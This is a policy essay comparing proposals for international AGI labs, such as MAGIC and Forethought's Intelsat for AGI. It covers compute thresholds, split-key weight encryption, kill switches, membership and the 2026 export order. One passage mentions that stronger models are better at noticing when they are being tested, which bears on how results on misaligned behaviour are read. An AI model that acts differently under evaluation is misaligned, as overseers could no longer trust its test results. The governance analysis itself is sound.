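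The promise on sovereignty would matter most and be the hardest to enforce. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* suggests that the first project to develop superintelligence, AI far beyond human ability, might be able to build an army quickly and disarm every other power without bloodshed. It would then decide for itself whether to give any power back. A country in good standing would have no kill switch and no part of the encrypted weights, so it would have to rely on the founders to restrain one another.

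Belfield notes the moral case for sharing a technology whose risks fall on everyone, but thinks many international agreements work more like deals. Under the Nagoya Protocol, for example, poorer countries get a share of the benefits when others use their genetic resources. For AI, they might offer training data or help prevent misuse on their territory. Developers have already collected a lot of data from the internet without such a deal, so help against misuse probably gives poorer countries more bargaining power. Open Global Investment offers poor countries less than either of the other designs. These countries would benefit if charities or public funds bought shares on their behalf, or if richer governments taxed the profits and spent some of the money abroad.

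### Why the United States would share control

Forethought's first reason for the United States to join is that allies would share the cost. This reason was more convincing before 2026. According to Zinner, Anthropic raised nearly $120 billion, before fees, from its IPO and an accompanying private sale. OpenAI's funding round in March brought in $122 billion. Together they raised about $75 billion more than the eight smaller founders would contribute to a trillion-dollar project. Investors also ask for less in return than allies would, since Anthropic's investors got hardly any votes.

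Private money has limits, though. Anthropic has commitments of about $900 billion, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, and The Business Times calculated that its cash and the money it was raising would cover only about a quarter of them. Seven technology companies bought the $26 billion of shares in the private sale, and five of them already sold Anthropic chips or computing capacity, directly or through partners. The Miami Herald reported that even Alphabet sold $10 billion of shares to Berkshire Hathaway after raising its spending forecast for the year. If AI revenue disappointed investors, or if a single training run did cost $1 trillion, allied governments' money would become much more attractive.

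Talent is another inducement. Forethought suggests that foreign researchers might hesitate to help the United States build AGI on its own, and that some Americans who would refuse to work for their own government might join an international project. They might also accept tighter security. But so far, American companies have had little difficulty attracting foreign researchers. The argument would be stronger if the alternative were a secret military programme, and the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon suggests that such a programme would meet resistance.

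The supply chain gives the allies their strongest leverage. A joint project could guarantee the United States first claim on the most advanced chips, persuade manufacturers to expand, and keep equipment away from countries that broke the rules. The Netherlands, Japan or South Korea could also threaten to withhold essential machines and components, or to sell them to China. But a Dutch ban would hurt ASML, one of the country's most important companies, and Japan and South Korea depend on American military protection. The chip companies are also tying themselves more closely to American developers. TSMC Partners, for example, was among the buyers in Anthropic's private sale.

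The other threats Forethought lists are harder to believe. Allies could ban American AI from their markets, but their businesses would lose access to the strongest models. They could stop their citizens from working on American projects, though researchers might emigrate instead. They could build a rival, which Belfield considers a second-best option but a useful source of leverage. But EFAI has a little over €1 billion for its first phase, roughly 1% of what Anthropic raised in one month. Forethought also mentions cyberattacks, strikes on data centres and war, which are hardly plausible from countries that rely on the United States for their defence.

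Forethought expects governments to behave differently if they come to believe that AGI is close and might leave them powerless. In one of its scenarios, American leaders think AI will matter about as much as electricity or the internet, and the main attraction of an international project is sharing costs. In the other, they take an intelligence explosion seriously, so they would accept much higher costs, and other countries' extreme threats would become more credible. An international project is more likely in the second scenario, but Forethought thinks the first is more likely to occur.

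Its strongest argument is that the United States would give up very little. Private companies control American frontier AI, so a project with a 52% American share would give the government more power over AGI than it has now. But a purely American project would do the same without giving allies a say in the most important decisions. To choose the shared project, the government would have to want something that only allies could provide, and in 2026 that was mainly chips and the machines that make them.

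The allies have a simpler reason to join, since they would otherwise have no control over AGI. They can already buy American models and shares, but not a guarantee that the models will remain available or, in Anthropic's case, any real influence over the company, so a vote on major decisions would probably be worth more to them than their 15% of the profits.

The companies would also have to agree, or be forced to. Forethought's proposal would offer them much larger training runs, and a company short of money might accept. But Bostrom points out that contract work may appeal to companies less than building AGI for themselves. Anthropic has commitments that run as late as 2045 and needs revenue from its models to pay for them. If the project owned the next model, it would have to take over some of those commitments or license the model back to Anthropic on generous terms.

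## A single authorised developer and a ban on others

A joint lab that competes with Anthropic and OpenAI has to match their spending and can't slow down without falling behind. Some proposals would solve both problems by making the joint lab the only organisation allowed to train models above a set limit and having governments stop others from doing so.

Forethought expects much of the benefit of an international project to come from such a monopoly. During an intelligence explosion, a developer with no close rival could pause, and pauses of even a few months might matter a great deal. It could also postpone the most dangerous uses, and its weights would be easier to protect.

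Competition keeps companies' own pauses short. In November 2026 Anthropic postponed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve its security and its work on alignment (getting AI systems to do what people intend). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objected that nobody outside the company could check the original date or the new one. Anthropic had earlier pledged to slow down only if every rival did the same. An exclusive lab would lose no customers by waiting, and its member governments could check whether training had stopped.

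All this assumes that the ban covers every serious competitor. If China stayed outside, an allied monopoly would end the race between American companies but not the one between countries.

### MAGIC

In *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023) describe an exclusive, highly secure lab that would focus on safety and be collectively supported by its members. They argue that testing a finished model comes too late, because a model might become dangerous during training. Someone therefore has to monitor the run and be able to abort it, which in their view requires one central facility and a ban on all others.

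The ban would use two compute thresholds. Above the lower one, the Frontier Threshold, a company would face close monitoring, detailed reporting and regular audits by the government of the country where it was training. Above the higher one, the Horizon Threshold, only MAGIC could train. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP. *Taking control* (Miotti, 2025), first written for the Bletchley Park summit, keeps that figure for the ban but makes the lower threshold stricter by requiring the company to show that its model is safe enough, whereas under the companies' voluntary policies an auditor has to show that it is dangerous.

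Members would order cloud providers, which rent out computing capacity, to refuse any training run above the limit. Hausenloy and colleagues thought countries would need no new monitoring at home, because providers already track how much their customers use. That was optimistic even in 2023, since Google trains its models in its own data centres and would have to enforce the limit on itself. A developer could also split a run between several providers, or train a model in stages, so that no single job reached the limit. The rule would have to count all the compute that went into a set of weights, and no single provider can see that total.

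Controls on chips would back up the providers. Members would keep a directory of advanced chips and refuse to sell them, their designs or the machines that make them to countries that stayed out or broke the rules. The small number of suppliers makes this more practical. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, compared with 6 to 59 manufacturers for each of the goods that nuclear suppliers control. He also describes a way to check chips without seeing what they compute. An auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that doesn't respond in time may be in use for an unreported training run. The check only works on chips the auditor knows about.

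Miotti also proposes an emergency "kill switch". Regulators would watch for signs of danger, alert one another, and order companies or data centres to stop a training run or withdraw a model. He wants regulators to practise this, for instance by taking ChatGPT offline for a few minutes.

Inside the lab, researchers would start with models about as capable as GPT-4 and look for designs that people could understand and keep within known bounds. They would build something stronger only after proving that the current model was safe, and if they couldn't prove it, they would stop and wait for a breakthrough. The lab could therefore be much smaller than a frontier company. Hausenloy and colleagues expect safer designs to be less capable at first, a loss in capability they call a "safety tax", and in an open market customers would choose the stronger product. The safety programme therefore depends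 on the ban. The programme could also last a long time without producing much because, as Miotti concedes, experts don't know how to demonstrate safety, and governments that had joined for the benefits might lose patience.

One reason for the proposed secrecy is that safety research could be misused. If MAGIC found a way to get the same ability from a smaller model, someone outside could apply the method to a large one. The computers would have no connection to the internet. Scientists would work in separate groups, undergo background checks and monitoring of their private lives, risk prison for leaks, and promise not to join similar projects after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project, which employed about 130,000 people at its peak, as evidence that a large project can be kept secret. Soviet spies worked inside the project, however, which weakens the example.

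Tight security conflicts with MAGIC's fourth feature, collective support. Any country could join, and the early benefits would be scientific results like AlphaFold's, which members could share at almost no cost. But the more nationalities the lab employed, the harder its secrets would be to keep. As a compromise, Hausenloy and colleagues propose that many countries join the ban but only a few people work on the most advanced research.

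They leave aside whether governments would agree to it. Miotti hoped that most of the major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the Bletchley Park summit, but three years later there was no such treaty.

### A narrower ban

MAGIC's ban would cover every large general-purpose model, including those that might help governments cope with the danger. Forethought's *International AI projects should promote differential AI development* proposes a monopoly only on training runs that exceed a compute threshold and aim to build AI that can automate AI research, automate chip design, or produce something catastrophic such as an engineered pathogen. Forethought considers automating AI research the most worrying of these abilities because it could set off an intelligence explosion.

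The Intelsat for AGI draft treaty would require anyone in a member country to get the project's approval before training a model with more than 10^27 FLOP. They would also have to accept oversight to verify that they weren't giving the model the ability to meaningfully automate AI research. An alternative would require no permission but make it illegal to build a model above the threshold with that ability. This would burden companies less, but nobody would check a run before it started.

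| | MAGIC | Forethought's narrower ban |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 10^24 FLOP | 10^27 FLOP |
| Above the limit | Only MAGIC may train | Others may train with permission and oversight |
| Main target | Advanced general-purpose AI | AI that can automate AI research |
| Still open to companies | Smaller models and specialised tools, such as medical imaging | Most commercial AI, including very large models |
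| Main weakness | Outlaws models that companies already sell | Dangerous abilities are hard to separate from useful ones |

Forethought proposes that governments subsidise or promise to buy AI for forecasting, policy analysis, education and negotiation. Some of these tools would be worth sharing even with a rival, since a program that finds treaties both sides would accept works better if both sides have it. Companies could keep doing advanced research and making money, so they would have less reason to oppose the plan, and other countries would have less reason to race.

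Enforcement looks manageable because few companies can afford training runs that large. The project could test models periodically during training or place its own supervisors inside the company. Violators could lose the right to train models or go to jail. Forethought compares the rule to the law against financial fraud, which works without a precise list of everything that counts as fraud.

It is unclear whether anyone could draw the line between permitted and forbidden models. A model that writes good software can already do much of the work of AI research, and software is one of the main things AI companies sell. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that AI had already contributed meaningfully to the design of the company's most recent models. He also described a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics once it got good enough at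 predicting text, which nobody could have confidently foreseen. A company therefore couldn't prove before training that its model would lack a forbidden ability. Testing the model after training wouldn't settle the question either because, as Forethought acknowledges, a customer might add the ability later by training the model further.

### How a compute threshold weakens

Both plans count operations, and an operation buys more every year. Suppose that better algorithms and data cut the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of *g* each year. After *t* years, a fixed limit of *T* operations permits models that would once have needed:

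*T* × *g*^*t*

In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), Anson Ho puts *g* at about 10, with an 80% chance that it lies between 2 and 50. Forethought's limit of 10^27 FLOP would then permit the equivalent of:

| Years after the limit | *g* = 2 | *g* = 10 | *g* = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 × 10^27 | 10^28 | 5 × 10^28 |
| 2 | 4 × 10^27 | 10^29 | 2.5 × 10^30 |
| 3 | 8 × 10^27 | 10^30 | 1.25 × 10^32 |

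MAGIC's limit was strict when it appeared. According to Belfield, GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train, 20 times the limit, so the plan would have forbidden companies from repeating a run that had already produced a commercial product. But at *g* = 10, they could have legally matched GPT-4 after log 20 ÷ log 10 = 1.3 years. It would have taken 4.3 years at *g* = 2 and about nine months at *g* = 50.

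Supporters of both plans expect to change the limit as algorithms improve. At *g* = 10, Forethought's limit would have to fall to MAGIC's within three years to remain as effective. Governments that disagreed about *g* would also disagree about how much to lower the limit each time.

They could disagree widely about *g*. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates it at about 3, based on the falling price of open models after allowing for cheaper hardware. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses the least compute with which anyone has reached each level of ability. This higher estimate may be more relevant to enforcing a ban, since a rule-breaker only has to repeat what someone else has already done. Distillation makes that easier. Epoch AI gives the early example of DistilBERT, a copy that kept 97% of the original model's abilities with 3% of its training compute.

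But a strict limit might slow this progress. *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, which summarises research from MIT, attributes most of the past decade's efficiency gains in pre-training to methods that help more as runs get larger. In one comparison that Epoch AI describes, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design at 10^15 FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10^16. Developers kept below a low limit would miss the larger gains, so the formula probably overstates how fast MAGIC's limit would weaken. The formula may be more accurate for Forethought's much higher limit.

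However, *g* may be rising. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) found that a measure of how badly OpenAI's models predict text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Some of that improvement came from using more compute, so it isn't a direct estimate of *g*.

The clearest evidence against a high compute threshold came from Anthropic. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released that year had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. Under the rule that Forethought published in January 2026, those models would not have needed permission, because they used less than a tenth of the threshold. According to *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs*, from the Chinese technology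 news site IT之家, Anthropic has recommended since June that regulation of large developers start at 10^25 FLOP instead of 10^26.

Limits based partly on perplexity, the same measure of text prediction, might hold up better. Pachocki proposes that companies agree on such limits and not cross them until they can monitor AI behaviour better. The limits would account for better algorithms as well as more compute, but they would cover only pre-training. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports an example from Kaplan. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3, which had more post-training, but scored only 137 on an index of ability, compared with 149 for o3. A limit on text prediction would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 first, although it was the weaker model.

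Kaplan would combine several measures, including tests of finished models and auditors who work inside the companies. Unlike any of these, compute can be known to a regulator before training starts. It therefore makes sense for the regulator to use a low compute threshold to decide who must be examined, and tests during training to decide who must stop.

### Protecting the project from its host

A more effective ban would make the project more valuable to anyone who seized it. To guard against an American takeover, Forethought proposes data centres spread over several countries, shared shutdown rights, and encrypted weights that at least six of the nine founders must agree to unlock.

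Encryption scrambles the file of weights with a key, a long random number, and the file is useless without it. A mathematical method can divide the key into shares so that a large enough group can rebuild it and a smaller group learns nothing about it. Suppose the key is 7 and any two of three people should be able to recover it. The designer draws a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at 7, such as *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and gives each person one point on it: (1, 10), (2, 13) or (3, 16). Countless lines pass through a single point, so one person can't tell where the line crosses the axis, but any two points determine the line and reveal the 7. To require six people out of nine, the designer uses a curve that takes six points to determine.

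The United States couldn't unlock the weights with only Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. It would also need the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea or Germany, and any four founders could block it by refusing. But six allies could rebuild the key without the United States, because every founder's share counts equally, however much each has invested. The United States would probably insist that the key couldn't be rebuilt without its share.

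Once the founders had unlocked a model to run it, the host could copy it or keep using it. Some processors decrypt data only inside a sealed area, but a government that holds the chips and has their designer under its jurisdiction is better placed than anyone to break the seal. Protection is even weaker during training, because the weights change constantly for weeks or months and would be in use just when the model first became powerful enough to be worth seizing. Split keys also can't stop a government from hiring the project's engineers and training the model again.

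The shutdown rights partly address this gap, since an ally that saw soldiers entering a data centre could switch it off, though the host could cut the cable first. Designers could guard against that by making the chips stop whenever they lose a signal from any founder, but then a network fault, a hacker or one resentful government could halt the whole project.

Forethought also wants the rules that shape the model's behaviour to prevent it from being loyal to any one country or person. This would help most against a sudden takeover by insiders, who might not have time to retrain the model.

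Hausenloy and colleagues would avoid a powerful host and suggest somewhere like Singapore, which has good relations with both the United States and China. Singapore could hardly use AGI to dominate the world, but it also couldn't do much to defend the site against a country that wanted to do so. Singapore might also struggle to supply enough electricity if the lab grew to frontier size. Belfield projected that the largest possible training run of 2030 would need 5 gigawatts.

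### One project or several

Critics of a monopoly worry that everything would depend on one organisation. Whether that is worse than the present depends on the kind of failure. Suppose, for illustration, that each of five companies had an independent 2% chance per year of letting a dangerous model escape or be stolen. The chance that at least one did so would be 1 − 0.98^5, or about 10%, so an exclusive lab would be safer if its own risk was below that. But an exclusive lab might be worse at handling a flaw its own staff missed, because it would have no other companies to catch its mistakes and no other models to help defend against a dangerous one.

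The harder objection is concentration of power, which was one of the author's main hesitations about Forethought's plan. Split keys and shared shutdown rights protect the founders from one another but do little for everyone else, who would face a single supplier of the most powerful technology in the world and could not legally build an alternative. Regulated private companies would at least compete with one another, and a government could use one against another. MAGIC would be open to more countries, but its small group of cleared researchers would know far more than the governments supervising them.

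A ban also gives people a reason to cheat. An H100 running at half its maximum speed performs about 4.3 × 10^21 operations in 100 days, so a run at MAGIC's limit would take about 230 H100s, or 29 ordinary servers, which could be hidden in an office building. A run at Forethought's limit would take about 230,000, which is a large data centre. MAGIC's lower limit would catch more of the dangerous models but be much harder to enforce. Better algorithms make enforcement harder still. After Anthropic's disclosure, backslashN (2026) worried in *backslashN's Shortform* that computers too small to monitor might soon be dangerous. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities need, and that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

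Secret projects also limit how long the exclusive lab could pause. If a hidden project had one-hundredth of the lab's compute and methods outside the lab improved tenfold a year, it would catch up with the paused lab in two years. It would need almost seven years if methods improved twofold a year, and just over one year if they improved fiftyfold. The lab could pause for longer if it kept its own discoveries secret, since fewer new methods would then reach hidden projects.

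That secrecy would slow safety research. Hausenloy and colleagues admit that a variety of groups would probably make faster progress than one, and they suggest a network of fewer than ten coordinated labs as a compromise. Outsiders could still study small models, but these may not behave like large ones. According to IT之家, the smallest of Anthropic's recent Claude models scored worst on an automated test for misaligned behaviour and the largest scored best, though Kaplan cautioned that stronger models are also better at noticing when they are being tested. Researchers outside the lab could spend years fixing faults that large models don't have, while staff inside were forbidden to describe the faults they found in those models.

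## Who may join

Membership matters far more in an exclusive lab than in an ordinary research centre, because countries outside the lab would have no legal way to build an alternative. Proposals for who should be a member fall into four main groups.

| Membership | Likely members | Main attraction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small club of US allies | The United States and about eight close partners | Most of the chips, companies and security ties already exist | Leaves out China and most of the world's people |
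| Middle powers | The EU, Canada and Australia, perhaps Britain, Japan, South Korea and India | Members could do without Washington's permission | Starts far behind and needs American chips |
| Both superpowers | The United States, China and others | Could end the race between them | Each would fear the other's spies |
| Open to all | Any state that accepts the rules | Widest possible ban on outside training | Slow bargaining and little secrecy |

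### Security and inclusion

New members bring money, researchers or chips, and a ban on outside training works better when more countries enforce it. But theft becomes likelier with every government that holds a copy of the weights. Suppose, for illustration, that each one had an independent 1% chance per year of losing its copy. The chance of at least one theft would be:

- 9 members: 1 − 0.99^9 ≈ 9%
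- 28 members: 1 − 0.99^28 ≈ 25%
- 100 members: 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 63%

Twenty-eight participants supported the Bletchley Declaration in 2023, and about 100 states have taken part in a Chinese-sponsored group on AI capacity-building, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). An international AI body that large would probably include some governments with much worse security than the rest.

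Excluding foreigners would not fully prevent espionage. Belfield gives the example of Klaus Fuchs, perhaps the Soviet Union's most important spy in the Manhattan Project, who was a German refugee with British citizenship, but several of the other spies were Americans. Belfield thinks allies could reassure the United States about security, as they already do when they share military intelligence. However, the strictest government facilities may require staff to be citizens, to have no close family in a hostile country, and to ask permission before travelling to a conference. An international lab with such rules would lose many of the foreign researchers it was meant to attract.

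Any country could join MAGIC's ban, but only a few people could take part in its research. The lab would choose scientists for their expertise, screen them for conflicts of interest and security risks, and draw them from as many countries as those requirements allowed. It would vet its findings before sharing them, even with researchers from member countries. Hausenloy and colleagues think states would still join for the economic benefits and greater safety.

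Under this bargain, the countries whose participation matters least also give up the least. Middle powers, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) defines them, host no frontier developer, so they lose little by promising not to train a frontier model. The United States and China would give up a great deal, and only a few of their scientists would gain access to the lab. Smaller signatories still matter in one respect, because a company that couldn't train at home might move to a "compute haven", Belfield's term for a country with advanced chips and no rules.

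### Forethought's nine founders

Forethought chose the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand as founders of its proposed Intelsat for AGI because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information through the Five Eyes. It added the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany because they are essential to the chip supply chain and could withhold supplies. Forethought suggests that a small group of democracies organise first and then approach the United States together, since as a bloc they would have more bargaining power and could do more to check American power afterwards.

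Forethought admits that the group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population". It defends the list as perhaps the only feasible alternative to one country making all the decisions. It prefers democracies because each member would fear domination by the others and insist on checks, and because few democratic leaders want to become dictators. Having nine members gives some protection against one bad leader, but much less if that leader is the American president, whose government would hold 52% of the votes.

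Forethought doesn't include Taiwan as a founder, which is surprising by its own criteria because TSMC gives Taiwan more power over the supply of chips than almost any other place has. The aim is to make China more likely to take part, and Taiwan could apply later under the name "Chinese Taipei". Belfield's partnership includes Taiwan from the start and doesn't seek Chinese membership.

This concession would leave Taiwan with no shutdown switch and no share of the key to the model weights, even though the project would rely on Taiwanese chips. It also might not persuade China to join. China wouldn't be a founder either, because Forethought presumes that the United States would refuse to include it. Chinese leaders might see late entry to a project with an American majority as a poor offer, whether or not Taiwan was a member.

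If China did accept, it could buy from the 23% of equity set aside for later members, companies and individuals. That is more than the 15% that the eight smaller founders would hold together, and the draft treaty does not limit how much one buyer can purchase. China could therefore end up with more votes than Britain, Japan and Germany combined, but without the physical safeguards that Forethought proposes for them. The founders would presumably add a limit before inviting anyone.

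### Both superpowers, or every state

Belfield considers a joint American and Chinese lab "neither feasible nor desirable". CERN, the ITER fusion project and the International Space Station all included rivals, but he points out that none of them had much military significance. A shared frontier lab would reveal to both governments technology that either might use against the other. Hausenloy and colleagues are more hopeful, and suggest that the United States and China could champion MAGIC together if they promised early on that every other nation could take part.

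Belfield instead proposes reassuring China while leaving it outside a joint project. The project would have to tell its members when a training run would start, how long it would last and how much compute it would use. It could share some of this with Beijing, along with edited results of safety tests. China would also have less reason to fear a surprise attack, because a government planning one would find it hard to win over several allies in secret. These measures would not give away any weights, but they would also give China no share in the technology, so it would still have a reason to build its own.

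China, at least officially, favours open membership. Its Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023 calls for the equality of all countries in developing and governing AI, and treats states as the only proper participants in international cooperation. Forethought believed a UN-led project would be more legitimate than its own plan and more likely to include China, but would involve more concessions to authoritarian governments and could stall in the Security Council.

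Diplomacy so far gives some idea of the difficulty. The United States and China both supported the Bletchley Declaration. In February 2025 more than 60 countries, including China and India, endorsed a statement at a summit in Paris, but the United States and Britain refused because it referred to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. A government that rejects even a declaration over its wording is unlikely to accept a system that gives each country one vote over AGI.

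### The export order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals from using its two strongest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said that the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. To comply, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone. It understood that officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, but argued that the flaws this had exposed were minor and that other public models could find them too.

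The Commerce Department required a licence to export the models or transfer them to a foreign person anywhere, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) called this an unprecedented use of export-control law. The department later allowed release to some trusted partners and ended the order on 30 June, after 18 days.

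The US cutoff of access to Anthropic's AI included close allies. *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (The News International, 2026) listed Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Japan and Italy among the countries affected, despite their intelligence-sharing agreements with Washington. Four of those six are on Forethought's list of founders.

The episode strengthened the case for middle powers to build their own models, since their access to foreign ones had proved as fragile as pessimists feared. It also weakened the case for a joint lab in the United States, such as the one Belfield proposed, because a similar order could suddenly bar the lab's British and Japanese engineers unless the law exempted the project.

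Reactions in Europe were divided. In The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*, Gitta Kutyniok of LMU Munich called for an "Airbus moment", with joint investment in models and chip design. Paul Röttger of the Oxford Internet Institute replied, in effect, that Europe could not compete with Fable or Mythos and should secure access through contracts, data-centre investment and trade threats.

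*Trump puts allies on notice* (Ya Libnan, 2026, reprinted from Axios) reports that the EU and several European countries joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies of critical minerals and AI components, while the restrictions were still in force. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access again. This is a problem for Forethought's plan, which relies on allies trading their place in the chip industry for a vote, because the Europeans agreed to cooperate on supply chains without even a guarantee that they could use the models.

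### A lab without the superpowers

The most developed proposal for a middle-power lab is *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development*, published in November 2025 by researchers from Oxford, the Mila institute in Montreal, RWTH Aachen, KAIST in South Korea and elsewhere. KAIST promoted it in January 2026. The paper describes a choice between "dependency" and "weakness". A country that relies on American or Chinese AI risks losing access, partly or completely, and a country that avoids foreign AI falls behind those that use it.

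One proposal recommends a partnership with a few core sites. Founding members would have the fullest role and others could take part as research partners, so the lab could widen its membership without showing everyone its most sensitive work. The proposal favours a partnership because the three options a country could try alone all have drawbacks. Buying access leaves the country exposed to a cut-off. Free models with published weights trail the best models, and governments may stop companies from publishing them once they become dangerous enough. A national champion costs each country a great deal and repeats work done in neighbouring countries.

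The available resources are smaller than this suggests. In an Epoch AI dataset of computing clusters, the G7 countries other than the United States had the equivalent of 79,000 H100s in October 2025, about 7% of the American total. The *Blueprint* relies on large gigafactories by 2027, but the EU will only choose its sites that year. The *Blueprint* also says that 87 of the 100 most-cited machine-learning researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That figure includes people who left for American companies long ago, so the lab would have to persuade many of them to return.

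The European Council on Foreign Relations' *Capability club*, published before India's AI summit in February 2026, proposes a looser arrangement in which the EU would start a club with Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan and South Korea. Members would jointly research alternatives to today's models. The EU would open its gigafactories to the others in return for money and access to their computers, and the club would offer poorer countries an alternative to American and Chinese AI.

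ECFR would leave regulation for later, because most of these governments are more interested in innovation. That makes the club easier to join, but members would begin building without common safety rules. Including India would let the club claim to represent more than rich countries. But India is outside the intelligence and defence alliances that most of the other members share, so the club would have to decide early what India's researchers could see.

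### Leicht's two answers

Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has made the strongest case for a middle-power lab and one of the strongest against it. In *Import Imperatives*, published in early 2026, he argued that middle powers couldn't build frontier AI and should buy it, hosting data centres for American companies in return for guaranteed access. His main worry about a home-grown project was that it would fail slowly. Officials who had spent several hundred million on a lab would keep waiting for results, and might force public services to use its inferior models, until it was too late to negotiate.

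He divided the buyer's risks into rising prices, rationed supply and a complete cut-off. A country could cope with high prices if it could switch suppliers, and with rationing if it bought from several places. He regarded a cut-off as a last resort that would ruin the exporting country's credibility for years. A few months later the US government imposed one, mainly over a domestic security concern, and access resumed within three weeks.

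Leicht (2026) argues in *The Moonshot* that if frontier AI is decisive and the United States is unreliable, a country needs its own frontier model whatever it costs. The core members of a serious lab would be the EU, Canada and Australia. He expects Britain, Japan and South Korea to hesitate because they have bilateral ties with Washington and need American protection, and he would let them join later at a higher price.

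In Leicht's plan, adding members does not necessarily make the coalition stronger. The United States could persuade one to leave by offering data centres and an exemption from export controls, and that member's departure would damage the others. Leicht would therefore have members irrevocably commit most of their money, staff and infrastructure at the start. This would be a large demand on parliaments, which can normally cancel a project after an election.

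In *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* (2026), an interview recorded on 19 June, Leicht put the cost of keeping up with the leaders at about $500 billion over four years, plus $100 billion for every six months of delay. The $500 billion alone is $125 billion a year, two and a half times what OpenAI has committed to spending on compute in 2026. The *Blueprint* gives a figure of about $21 billion, but only for one leading computing cluster in 2028. On Leicht's estimate, the cost will have risen by nearly $200 billion by the time EFAI, the European lab launched in December, starts work in 2027.

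Getting American technology may be harder than raising the money. Leicht estimates that the project would need about three million of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100. Its engineers would also want American AI coding tools, at least until they had built their own. Washington could withhold both, impose tariffs or stop sharing intelligence. Leicht suggests that members respond by threatening to restrict exports of Dutch lithography machines and, if South Korea joined, its memory chips. But South Korea is among the countries he expects to stay out, which would weaken the threat. He thinks the project probably won't happen.

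### Access instead of membership

Several writers would use the same leverage for a more modest aim. In *The Future's Not Set*, the Substack author guywj replied to Leicht that middle powers should first pool their positions in the chip supply chain and bargain for guaranteed access to frontier models. This would need similar political commitment but no $500 billion lab, and the coalition could still build one if the bargaining failed. Before the June order, Leicht and Ball (2026) argued in *The Race Worth Winning* that middle powers could compete and even lead at putting frontier AI to use in their governments and economies.

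The best strategy depends on how the technology develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy and two Carnegie colleagues, 2026) describes four scenarios that differ in the speed of progress and the gap between the best models and cheap alternatives. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. Companies learn to prevent others from copying their models, national security agencies restrict the strongest ones, and the United States has the means and the motive to shut other countries out. The other three, "Transform or Die", "Tiered Access" and "Adopt for Advantage", have slower progress, a smaller gap, or both.

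Winter-Levy and his colleagues find that control over some part of the supply chain helps in almost every scenario, and most in the dangerous ones. A joint lab would help in fewer scenarios. If the gap to the frontier is small, members could download a nearly equivalent model for free. If it is large and growing, they would need the lab most but have the least chance of catching up.

### Switzerland and the small print

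Membership rules can exclude a desirable member. CERN's founders chose Switzerland as the laboratory's site partly for its neutrality. In spring 2025, Swissinfo reported that the country might be left out of the EU's "CERN for AI", although it had one of the world's ten fastest supercomputers, two leading technical universities and research offices of Google, Microsoft and OpenAI.

Switzerland's obstacle to joining was mainly its relationship with the EU. Talks on a general agreement between the two had collapsed in 2021, and Swiss universities had only just regained access to EU research programmes. Andrea Rizzoli of the Dalle Molle Institute in Lugano expected them to lose it again if a new agreement failed. He also feared that the EU would treat AI as a strategic field, as it already does cybersecurity, and exclude outsiders on principle. Max Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations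 thought that Switzerland still had a chance and that a bigger group would be more successful.

Switzerland isn't among EFAI's founders, and its case shows a risk for other designs that tie entry to existing alliances. A country could lose its place in an AI project because of a dispute over trade or migration that its researchers have no power to resolve.

### Admission, expulsion and holdouts

Forethought proposes the clearest rules on admission. Governments, and companies worth over $1 trillion, could join by buying equity and accepting the project's rules, and rejecting a willing applicant would take a two-thirds majority. Only countries that had made more than 1% of the investment would sit on the board of governors. If the project cost $1 trillion, a seat would cost over $10 billion, so the price alone would keep most countries off the board. Belfield would also judge applicants on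 their conduct, and might first require them to join an agreement that denies advanced chips to countries without certified AI regulation.

The proposals give much less detail on removing members. MAGIC would rely on its controls on chip sales. Under Forethought's draft, enforcement requires a two-thirds majority, so the other members could never punish the United States by vote. Expelling a smaller founder would be formally possible but difficult. The others would have to re-encrypt the weights with new keys, disable the country's shutdown switch and abandon any data centre on its territory. A government that expected to be expelled could use the switch first. Suspension would be easier, since the project could cut off a member's access to the models and restore it later.

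If the United States stayed out of a ban, most of the world's frontier developers could continue, and a treaty among other countries would achieve almost nothing. Hausenloy and colleagues therefore imagine national bans in the United States and a few other countries, followed by a treaty.

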